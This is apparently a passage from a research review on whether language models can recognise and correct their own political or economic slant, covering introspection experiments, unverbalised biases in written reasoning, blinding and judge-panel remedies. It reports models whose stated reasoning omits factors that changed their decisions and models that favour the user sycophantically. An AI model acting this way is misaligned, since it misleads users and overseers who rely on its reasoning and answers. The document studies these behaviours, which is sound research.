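The average gap was 2.84, which puts ChatGPT's answers at 1.81, near the far left end. By this measure, ChatGPT correctly reported the direction of its lean but greatly understated how far it leaned.

The size of that gap is doubtful, because the researchers matched ChatGPT's answers to the typical answers of each political group. If 1 means "strongly agree", and people on the far left average 1.4 and people at the centre average 1.8, then an answer of 1 from ChatGPT is more extreme than the far-left average, even though many centrists also answer 1. ChatGPT gave this kind of answer every time on gay rights and on subsidies for renewable energy. The average gap on environmental questions was about 4.2, which is possible only because the method allows positions beyond the left end of the scale.

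For a test about fiscal stimulus, the most relevant questions concern the size of government, such as whether it should provide jobs for everyone. The gap on those questions was only 0.22 and could have been due to chance. One overall self-placement can therefore fit some subjects and not others, so researchers should ask about the specific subject they have measured.

Becchetti and Solferino had no generic control. ChatGPT's training text probably includes reports that chatbots lean left, so it might have given 4.65 for any AI assistant, not just itself. Most of their survey questions also concern values rather than how to interpret evidence.

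### Judging one's own articles

*Through the LLM Looking Glass* (Kennedy, Imani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise slant in text they have written. Seven small open models wrote articles on political topics from a Democratic, a Republican and an unspecified perspective. They did the same for economic headlines, with socialist and capitalist journalists in place of the two parties. Each model then read its own articles and chose the one it preferred, without being told how they were produced.

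When the choice was between the two political sides, all seven models chose the Democratic article more often, from 52 per cent of the time for Cohere's Command R7B to 76 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4. Most split almost evenly between socialist and capitalist articles, but Alibaba's Qwen chose the socialist one 67 per cent of the time.

In another test, the models had to pick the neutral article from three on the same economic headline. They were right 68 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. But when asked which of three economic articles they preferred, they chose the neutral one only 27 to 40 per cent of the time. GLM, a Chinese model, identified the neutral article in 78 per cent of cases but preferred it in 27 per cent.

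This shows that a model can detect slant and still favour slanted text. It isn't quite evidence of a blind spot, because preferring an article is different from thinking it fair; people often enjoy a well-argued opinion column they know is one-sided. When Kennedy and colleagues asked models which article was less biased instead of which they preferred, Command R7B mostly made the same choices, while Qwen and Mistral changed theirs more often.

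The test also can't show whether models detect their ordinary slant. The researchers counted an article as neutral if the instructions didn't specify a perspective. If a model leans towards government intervention by default, its "neutral" article will have that lean, and the model will get credit for calling it neutral. Models also judged only their own articles. To find out whether they are especially lenient towards their own work, researchers would need to have them judge other models' articles too, without revealing which model wrote each one.

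### Bias that direct questions miss

A model can also pass a direct test of bias and fail an indirect one. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 standard tests of bias. Some questions gave too little information to answer, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, to see whether the model would fall back on a stereotype. In 98 per cent of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that there was not enough information.

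The researchers then gave eight models an indirect test. A typical prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" and asks the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

bias = share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype + share of Ben's words that fit it − 1

A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means no lean. If three of Julia's seven words and six of Ben's seven fit the stereotype, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or 0.29. Across the eight models, the researchers found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one example, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black".

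The associations also predicted GPT-4's decisions. It tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for lower-status jobs and candidates with white names for higher-status ones. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly failed to find any.

Some of these answers would have been hard for anyone to mark as biased. Suggesting that Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings may be reasonable in a single case. The bias appears when a model does this repeatedly, and a model that reviews one answer at a time can't detect the pattern. The same would be true for a single answer about the stimulus. This explanation works less well for the list of words about race, where the pattern is obvious in one response.

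Bai and colleagues warn against equating their scores with implicit bias in people. The best-known human test measures how quickly people pair words, whereas the models made explicit choices, and neither method shows whether a bias is unconscious. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a later evaluation of medical decisions, also found more bias in comparisons than in separate judgments.

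Comparisons seem to help with self-report as well. Blandfort and Pawar gave models two situations and asked in which one they would be more likely to act in a certain way. The answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22, compared with 0.04 when models were asked directly for a rate. A model may therefore be better at choosing which of two stimulus questions it will answer with more slant than at estimating the amount of slant in either answer. The generic question from a description also did better than direct self-report, at 0.16, so the comparison would need a generic control too.

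## Whether stated reasoning or introspection reveals the slant

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this might reveal their slant without their being asked about it. For example, a model might remark that a study's conclusion seems implausible. A model might also have some access to its own workings that readers of its answers lack. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on simpler matters than economic evidence.

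### Factors missing from the written reasoning

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for unverbalised biases, which are factors that shift a model's answers but don't appear in its written reasoning. They count any systematic shift as a bias, whether or not it is unfair. They ran the search on seven models and three tasks: deciding whom to interview for a job (1,336 CVs), which loans to approve (2,500 applications) and which students to admit to university (1,500 applications).

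To start the search, a language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes factors that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It doesn't see the tested model's answers, so it can't pick out a pattern that arose by chance. It also writes instructions for adding each factor to an application and for removing it. Another language model then discards factors for which the two versions of an application also differ in other ways, which eliminated 42 per cent of the proposed factors.

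The tested model decides on both versions of each application. Even if gender has no effect, some decisions will change, because a small change in wording can tip a close case. But about as many of those changes should favour men as women. The researchers look for an imbalance too large to be due to chance, and set a stricter standard when they test more factors. They also have a language model read the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If the reasoning cites the factor as a consideration in more than 30 per cent of these cases, they drop it from the list of unverbalised biases.

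In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either decision. In the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt as too high for their income, but in the approval it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who read only that one.

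The table shows the main results. The last column gives the change in the acceptance rate, in percentage points.

| Task | Factor that helped the applicant | Models affected | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Being a woman | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | A Black-sounding name or similar cue | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaking Spanish | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Being a woman | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
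| Loans | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | A formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Being a woman | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The individual effects are less certain than the overall pattern, since about a third of those reported have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero. But every gender effect favoured women and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities, which would be very unlikely if the effects were noise.

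The search also worked fairly well on biases that the researchers had planted. They instructed a Gemma model to favour or penalise particular factors, secretly in 40 cases and openly in another 40. The search found 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to make it more likely to state its biases. On loans, QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, showed as many unverbalised biases as a related Qwen model that wasn't.

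### What follows from an omission

If applicants from minority religions get more approvals when their applications are otherwise identical, then religion affects the model's decisions, and a full account of those decisions would have to mention it at least sometimes. A reader therefore can't conclude from a factor's absence in the reasoning that it had no effect. The omission doesn't prove concealment, nor does it make the reasoning useless, because the model may still need the written steps to reach an answer.

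It is less clear how often a candid model would mention the factor. In the religion example, the effect was 3.7 percentage points over 2,500 applications, a net change of about 90 decisions. The published p-value implies that about 350 decisions changed in all, roughly 220 in favour of minority religions and 130 against. If chance changes are equally likely in both directions, religion needs to account for only the surplus of 90, or about a quarter of the changed decisions. A model that cited religion in exactly those cases would fall below the 30 per cent cut-off, so the search would flag it even though it was candid. Claude cited religion in 12.4 per cent of cases, about half the candid model's rate, so the finding still holds. But the cut-off should depend on how many decisions change by chance.

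A mention doesn't prove candour, because the search also counts dismissals as mentions. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more than the other models, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its initial responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. If the background influenced the decision anyway, the search would still count it as disclosed. Similarly, if a model wrote that a study's conclusion had no influence on its rating, the search would count that denial as disclosure. Such denials are among the most important cases to check when looking for slant.

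### Applying the method to contested evidence

Arcuschin and colleagues point out that researchers could replace the yes-or-no decision with any relevant measurement. For example, when a model rates a study of the 2009 stimulus, researchers could vary the direction of the result, the author's university or the party of the president who signed the law, and check whether the model's reasoning cites the detail they changed.

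This would need more care than the loan test. Researchers would again have to subtract the difference in ratings that the model's prior belief justifies. Because almost any discussion of a study states what it found, they would also have to check whether the model gives the finding as a reason for its rating, not just whether the response mentions it.

A lean that a model acquired in training is harder to test. Researchers can replace Obama's name with Bush's, but they can't remove a general tendency to believe in large multipliers. They can partly get around this by comparing the model's usual answers with those it gives in a role. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a model impersonate a Republican, its rate of agreement with political statements moved 1.6 to 3 times as far as when it impersonated a Democrat. The researchers suggest that its default position was already closer to the Democrats'.

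The written reasoning can also be an accurate record of a slanted process. Suppose a model recalls four studies that found large effects of economic stimulus and one that found a small effect, weighs all five fairly, and concludes that the effect was large. Every step is written down accurately, but the slant is in which studies the model recalled. To find it, researchers could ask the model the same question many times and count how often it mentions each study on a fixed list. They could then add the studies it rarely recalled to the prompt and see whether the conclusion changes.

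### The dispute over privileged access

Even if its written reasoning is incomplete, a model might still be able to report its slant more directly. That would require privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own workings that an outside observer with the same behavioural record would lack. People tend to overrate their own privileged access, a bias known as the introspection illusion, so researchers need a test that doesn't rely on what the model says about itself.

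In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own short answers, such as the second character of a word or whether a number would be even. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number of facts about Llama's answers and had both models predict Llama's behaviour on new sets of questions. Llama was right 48.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 31.8 per cent, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4 per cent of the time and Llama 36.6 per cent.

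More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude's answers, without describing the new behaviour to it. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

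Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that similarity alone could give a model the same advantage in predicting itself. Two models with nearly the same training will predict each other well even if neither can introspect, and any model is more similar to itself than to another model. A fair comparison therefore needs a second model that is nearly identical to the first, such as one that went through the same training from a different random starting point.

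"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can measure a model's knowledge directly. For example, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and also asked the model which was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage. On grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Models also showed no advantage when choosing the next word in nonsense sentences, which have no correct answer that could lead them all to the same choice.

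This weakens the earlier finding but doesn't refute it. Binder and colleagues didn't compare a model with a near twin, so similarity may explain part of Llama's advantage. But Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and the models in the earlier study were also poor at it before training. Comparing twins is also limited because if two models assign almost the same probabilities, even perfect access to its own probabilities would give a model very little advantage. Researchers could combine the designs by training a model and its near twin on the same facts about the model, then testing which predicts it better.

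*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has since reported that frontier models have privileged access to how they will respond, based on tests designed to rule out inference from outside, but success on one task did not readily transfer to others.

Even if Binder and colleagues are right, the access they describe may not help much in detecting slant. They suspect that a model predicts the second character of its answer by working out the answer internally and then reading off the character. This would be real access, since GPT-4o can't run Llama's network, but only to the answer and not to the reasons behind it. This mechanism would also explain why models failed to predict features of long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Being swayed by a hint or a challenge from the user is closer to a bias, and Llama had no advantage in predicting whether this would happen to its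 own answers. Its accuracy was 74.5 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent for GPT-4o predicting Llama.

### Reporting habits learned in training

A slant is more like a trained habit than a single answer. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. The models could then report the tendency, although nothing in the conversation indicated it. Betley and colleagues also found that models trained to write insecure code described their code as insecure. Song and colleagues offer a less impressive explanation for results of this kind. Text from pretraining may already link insecure code with that description, so models could learn the description along with the habit.

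Plunkett and colleagues made that explanation less likely by using habits with no familiar name. They invented 100 characters, each making a different kind of purchase, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. They gave each character random weights for five features, such as a flat's ceiling height and natural light, and trained GPT-4o on 50 choices per character without showing it the weights. They then estimated the weights behind the model's new choices and asked it, in separate conversations, to state them. The stated and estimated weights correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.10 for the original GPT-4o, which had not learned these preferences.

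Training GPT-4o on correct reports for half the characters raised its correlation for the other half to 0.74. For characters it had never seen, whose preferences it had to supply itself, training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about what people want could guide both the choices and the reports. The researchers also leave open whether the model introspects at all, since learning a preference may simply create a disposition to describe it correctly.

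A follow-up, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), found that a model can act on a preference well before it can report it. Partway through training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated at 0.82 with the weights it was meant to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. With more training on choices alone, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices but never to report them accurately.

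The researchers also trained 32 pairs of models with similar choices, one model in each pair accurate in its reports and the other not. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate models (an average similarity of 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). This overlap suggests that the accurate models' reports depend on the preference itself. Researchers could look for the same overlap when a model reports on its slant, though these experiments covered only simple preferences over five features.

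### Detecting a concept planted in the network

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model notices changes to its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. To isolate the concept of capital letters, for example, he recorded a model's activations on a text in capitals and subtracted those for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations during a new conversation, told it that researchers might have planted a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything that could have given the concept away.

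At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes through something other than the model's earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, rather than just being pushed towards a certain word. He has only indirect evidence that the models meet this last condition.

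A model can detect a planted concept without knowing what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) planted 821 concepts in two large open models. One of them, Qwen, detected up to 53.9 per cent of the concepts, depending on where in the network they were planted, but correctly named at most 13.9 per cent. When it named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If the researchers stopped planting the concept before Qwen began its answer, it detected about as many but mentioned the right concept much less often. Qwen seems to detect that something is unusual, and the planted concept then seems to make the right word more likely to appear in the answer.

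Models that report a planted thought may be responding to anything unusual, rather than specifically detecting a change to their activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition that told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activations alone. Two models that had passed the original test often reported a planted thought here too. They also couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from manipulated activations when given both as options.

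In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects a planted concept. By default, certain features in the later layers of the network promote the answer "No". A planted concept activates many features in earlier layers, which suppress the later ones and allow the model to answer "Yes". Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts of the network. The ability to detect planted concepts appeared only after preference training. Before post-training, the model reported a planted concept about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one.

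They also found that a trained habit of refusal hides much of the ability. When they removed the internal signal associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model's "no" may therefore be partly a default reply. The same could be true when a model denies having a slant, though nobody has tested this.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a simpler task in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*. They altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence was affected. The final base model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, but a simple statistical classifier that read the model's activations reached 99.1 per cent. The classifier was right 37.2 per cent of the time even on an untrained network with random weights, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. The alteration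 leaves such an obvious trace that a model can find it without any general ability to inspect itself.

### How far this carries over to slant

Most of these results concern a sudden change. A planted concept makes the network's activity differ from what the rest of the conversation would produce, and the model may be detecting only this mismatch. A slant from training is part of the model's normal activity in every conversation, so a mechanism that responds to unusual activity would not detect it.

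A planted concept is also a strong signal. In the nine-sentence test, the alteration was four times as large as the model's typical activations. The slants that Lee and colleagues measured on economic findings were small by comparison. Even a model that detected a slant as Qwen detects a planted concept might detect only that something was wrong, not whether its answers favoured the stimulus or its critics. That would be no more useful than a general admission that AI systems may be biased.

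The experiments on trained preferences are more relevant, because those preferences are also part of the model's normal activity. But each preference consists of only five weights, which the researchers taught with consistent examples. A slant on the stimulus could be spread over thousands of small choices, such as which study to name first or how much doubt to express about a method.

Suppose 100 long answers each involve 1,000 such choices, and each choice independently has a 51 per cent chance of favouring the stimulus. In a typical answer, 510 choices will favour it and 490 won't. An imbalance at least that large would occur more than half the time even with no slant, so a single answer gives almost no evidence of one. Across all 100 answers, about 51,000 of the 100,000 choices will favour the stimulus, which is more than six standard deviations from an even split, so someone who counted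 them would easily find the slant. To detect it by introspection, the model would need some part of its network to represent the overall tendency, because a report on any single choice would be of little use.

The slant may be less scattered than this. Macar and colleagues cite research in which a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. When Gaebler and colleagues trained models to lean one way, the lean spread to political topics left out of the training, as it might if many topics share an internal representation. If a slant on fiscal policy has a similarly compact source, a model could in principle learn to report it. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) found that models can learn to report internal facts that researchers can verify, such as which of a layer's many specialised sub-networks responded most strongly to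 a given word. To train a model to report its slant this way, researchers would first have to find what produces the slant inside the network.

### A result that would show a model can sense its slant

The best evidence would come from slants that researchers planted themselves. They could train many copies of one open model, each on summaries of economic research that lean slightly to one side, with the direction chosen at random for each topic. One copy might learn to favour large effects of stimulus and small effects of minimum wages, and another the reverse. The summaries would never describe the lean, and the random combinations would have no familiar political label.

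Researchers would then measure each copy's slant and ask the copy, in a new conversation, which way it leans on each topic and by how much. If a copy's report matched its own slant better than the other copies' slants, neither similarity nor general knowledge of AI systems could explain the difference, since the copies would otherwise be nearly identical.

A copy might still have learned an accurate self-description along with the slant, without access to the slant itself. To test this, researchers could ask the copy to describe its slant on topics that the training didn't cover but the slant had spread to. An outside model would try to predict the slant on those topics from the same training summaries. If the copy did better, it would have information that the summaries didn't provide.

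Researchers would also need to change the slant directly. They could weaken the activations that carry it until the measured slant shrank, then ask the model the same question again. If the reported slant shrank by a similar amount, but equally large changes elsewhere in the network did not affect the report, the model would be detecting its own slant. None of the studies described here includes this test for a slant in how a model interprets evidence.

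If the copies failed, the cause could still be a trained habit of denying any slant. Researchers should therefore also ask each copy which of two topics it is more slanted on, because "I am balanced" doesn't answer that question.

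## What helps a model correct its slant

Training might remove a slant that the model could never describe. A model might also describe its slant accurately and still give slanted answers. Some remedies may change only how an answer sounds, for example by adding "economists disagree" to a summary that still leaves out one side's studies. Researchers therefore need to measure a remedy's effect on the answers separately from its effect on how the model describes them.

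### Telling a model to ignore something

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore whatever might bias it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, by Brian Christian and Matan Mazor, tested this on two older models, the small, open Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

In the first task, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" always helped the person. Each of 65 scenarios came in eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, plus one that mentioned neither. The blind baseline is a model's answer to that last version, which leaves out the possibly biasing information.

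The table shows how far the models' answers were from the blind baseline on average, regardless of direction. The unit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes". A difference of 1.34 would move a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 79 or 21 per cent, and 3.85 would move it to 98 or 2 per cent.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
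| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only the redacted copy that follows | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the baseline. The first three reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. With the redacted copy, the researchers could no longer detect any difference between groups, but individual answers were still far from what the model would have said without the information. A test of group averages alone would have missed this.

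Some of the increase may be unrelated to race or gender, since an extra instruction can raise a model's confidence in general. The scale also exaggerates the practical effect when confidence is already near 100 per cent, because moving from 99.9 to 99.998 per cent changes no decision.

In some scenarios the correction went too far. GPT-4.1 favoured men for a scholarship by 0.67, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. The students in the experiments by Petty and colleagues overcorrected in a similar way. To follow such an instruction, a model has to work out an answer it never gave, while the details it should ignore are still in the conversation and influencing each word. People who know how something turned out have the same trouble reconstructing what they would have predicted.

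The second task tested sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning. The model always read both sides' accounts, and only the labels "my side" and "their side" changed. Qwen favoured the same party by 16.1 more when that party was the user, and GPT-4.1 by 9.3. No instruction came close to correcting Qwen's slant. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.9.

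### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a model can put the question to a copy of itself that has never seen the biasing detail. Christian and Mazor gave Qwen and GPT-4.1 a tool for this. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 24 per cent, but they almost never used it when told not to discriminate. They also made mistakes in hiding the information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but it left in "he" or "she" in a third of its requests under the "ignore" instruction.

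The researchers therefore redacted the questions themselves and gave each model the answer its blinded copy had produced. Both models usually adopted that answer. Their final answers were closer to the baseline than the ones they gave with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

A model can detect its slant without introspection by comparing its answers with those of a copy that can't see a particular detail. Suppose the model approves a loan and the copy rejects it. If this happens consistently when they repeat the exercise, the hidden detail must be affecting the decision. An outside observer who saw both sets of answers could conclude the same without knowing anything about the network. The model relies on the same evidence, but has the advantage that it can run the experiment on itself.

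The blinded copy helped less with sycophancy. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's answer 83 per cent of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76 per cent when it didn't, so some sycophancy remained, though much less than with instructions alone. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That could explain the gap, but the same pattern would appear if a model weighed the copy's answer against its own first impression, which already favoured the user.

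### What blinding can and can't remove

For a question about the 2009 stimulus, researchers can hide several details:

| Detail | How to hide it | What may still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and universities | Delete names, affiliations and filenames | A well-known dataset or method |
| Party in power | Write "the government" | The size and date of the package |
| The user's politics | Send the question without the earlier conversation | Loaded words in the question |
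| Direction of the result | Show only the study's methods | The model's memory of the paper |

Authors' names are worth hiding from a model that rates papers. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, had four models rate economics papers under different names. Three of them rated the same papers higher with the names of top male economists or elite universities than with no names. Human reviewers do this too. In an experiment the paper describes, 23 per cent of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when they saw a Nobel laureate's name on it, 48 per cent when they saw no name, and 65 per cent when they saw the name of a little-known co-author. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities lowered acceptance rates for people at top institutions.

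Even a filename can change the mark a model gives a document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three recent models to mark the writing in four documents, each out of 10, changing only the filename. The largest difference for a single document was 0.85 points, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon marked one document 0.24 points higher when the filename attributed it to "Chen" instead of "Sergey", and another 0.35 points lower. Over all four documents the difference averaged only 0.05, so researchers should compare blinded and unblinded answers document by document.

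Hiding the direction of a result from a model needs more care, because doubting a surprising study can be reasonable. Researchers could first ask the model to rate the study's methods, then reveal the result and check whether the rating falls further than the model's prior belief justifies.

Models can also work out who a text is about after the names are removed. According to *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), commercial models identified the company behind 62 to 74 per cent of news items from which the researchers had removed the names. Similarly, a model that reads about a $787 billion stimulus package passed in February 2009 can easily work out who was president. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a useful check, in which researchers give a model the masked text and ask it to guess the company, industry and date. For the stimulus package, they could ask for the country,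 the year and the party in power.

Redaction cannot remove a model's existing beliefs, because the blinded copy has the same ones. Blinding can also make an answer worse. In the earlier invented example, a panel of economists estimates that the stimulus added 1.5 million jobs, while a model answers 1.3 million to conservatives and 2.0 million to users who don't mention their politics. A blinded copy would also answer 2.0 million. Giving conservatives that answer too would remove the sycophancy but increase the distance from the panel's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 million.

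More training may not remove such a belief either. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model completed political sentences in a partisan voice, while the post-trained model listed arguments from several sides. Yet the post-trained model's activations still separated Republican from Democratic tweets, and in earlier work, strengthening that pattern had made it write partisan text again. The study covered only one small model, and even a fair model would need to represent party differences to recognise a partisan speech. But the results show that balanced answers are weak evidence that training has removed the capacity for slanted ones.

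### Instructions to be neutral

Telling a model to be balanced, without naming a particular influence to ignore, had mixed results in one test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own even-handedness instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, using paired requests about subjects such as Keynes and Milton Friedman. The score for treating both sides in a similar tone rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but the score for helpfulness fell from 64.3 to 52.4 per cent, so the average of the two hardly changed.

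The better tone is a real improvement, but it came with vaguer answers. This drawback is easier to see in Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, because the questions had correct answers. When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to reason about bias before it answered, its "unknown" replies rose from 7 to 27 per cent on questions where the text gave the answer, and its accuracy fell from 89 to 71 per cent. Llama 2, another old model, labelled more than 90 per cent of unbiased answers as biased, which suggests it hadn't learned to recognise bias.

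*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be "neutral and unbiased" did little to reduce their preference for themselves over rival models. People perceive less slant when models are told to be neutral, but nobody has shown that such instructions make a model weigh conflicting studies more fairly.

### Arguing against its own view

Another idea is to show the model the best case against its position. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) had models rate their agreement with political statements from −10 to 10. Two copies of the same model then argued for and against each statement, and a third copy gave a new rating after reading the debate. In some debates, the researchers told the copy defending the model's original view to argue badly.

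Fair debates often strengthened the original lean, especially a moderate one. They sometimes changed the rating, though, and on social issues GPT-4's rating moved more after fair debates than after rigged ones.

Rennard and colleagues treat a view that a model still holds after debate as a more entrenched bias, but it could also be a well-founded belief. For example, one of their test statements was that red cars are faster than yellow ones, and a model that keeps rejecting it isn't biased. Most of the other statements concerned values. The experiment measured how firmly models held their views, not whether they recognised their own slant.

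Self-debate is also weak on questions of evidence, because the debaters and the judge have the same training. If a model seldom recalls Ramey's estimates, the copy arguing against the stimulus may not mention them either. A debate can give users the other side's arguments, but it does not reliably reduce slant.

### Review by other models

A reviewer with different training might notice what the first model missed. This depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Researchers can express the overlap as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

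effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n judges is worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

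More capable models can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. Reviewers also need to be accurate for their independence to be useful. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 judges and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, but GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok had reached 93.3 per cent by themselves.

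Errors are especially hard for a reviewer to catch when it makes them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it made the same mistake.

These studies all had answer keys, which contested questions lack. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used three judges, chosen for their different political leans, to score a text meant to be balanced on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges nearly agreed, with an average score of 15.5, but their agreement doesn't show whether they share a slant or the text leaned left.

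A reviewer is more useful for finding specific faults than for voting on whether an answer is fair. If the reviewer points out that a summary leaves out Ramey's estimates or includes criticism of only one side's methods, anyone can check. This makes the slant easier to recognise, though the recognition comes from outside the model. Researchers still have to measure whether the revised answer is less slanted.

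### Training for balance and training for candour

Phan and colleagues achieved the clearest reduction in measured slant by training Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, without asking it to report its own slant. For half of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a right-wing spin. It then judged where each of Qwen's answers fell between the two, and training rewarded helpful answers near the middle. The other half were requests to praise or criticise one side, and training rewarded helpful responses to them.

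Training improved Qwen's scores without requiring it to recognise its slant. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, its score for similar tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which were not part of the training, its score for even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

The method defines "balanced" as halfway between the two example answers, so its results depend on those examples. The midpoint is a reasonable target for tone but not for empirical claims. If one example put the fiscal multiplier at 2.5 and the other at zero, the midpoint would be 1.25, whatever the research showed.

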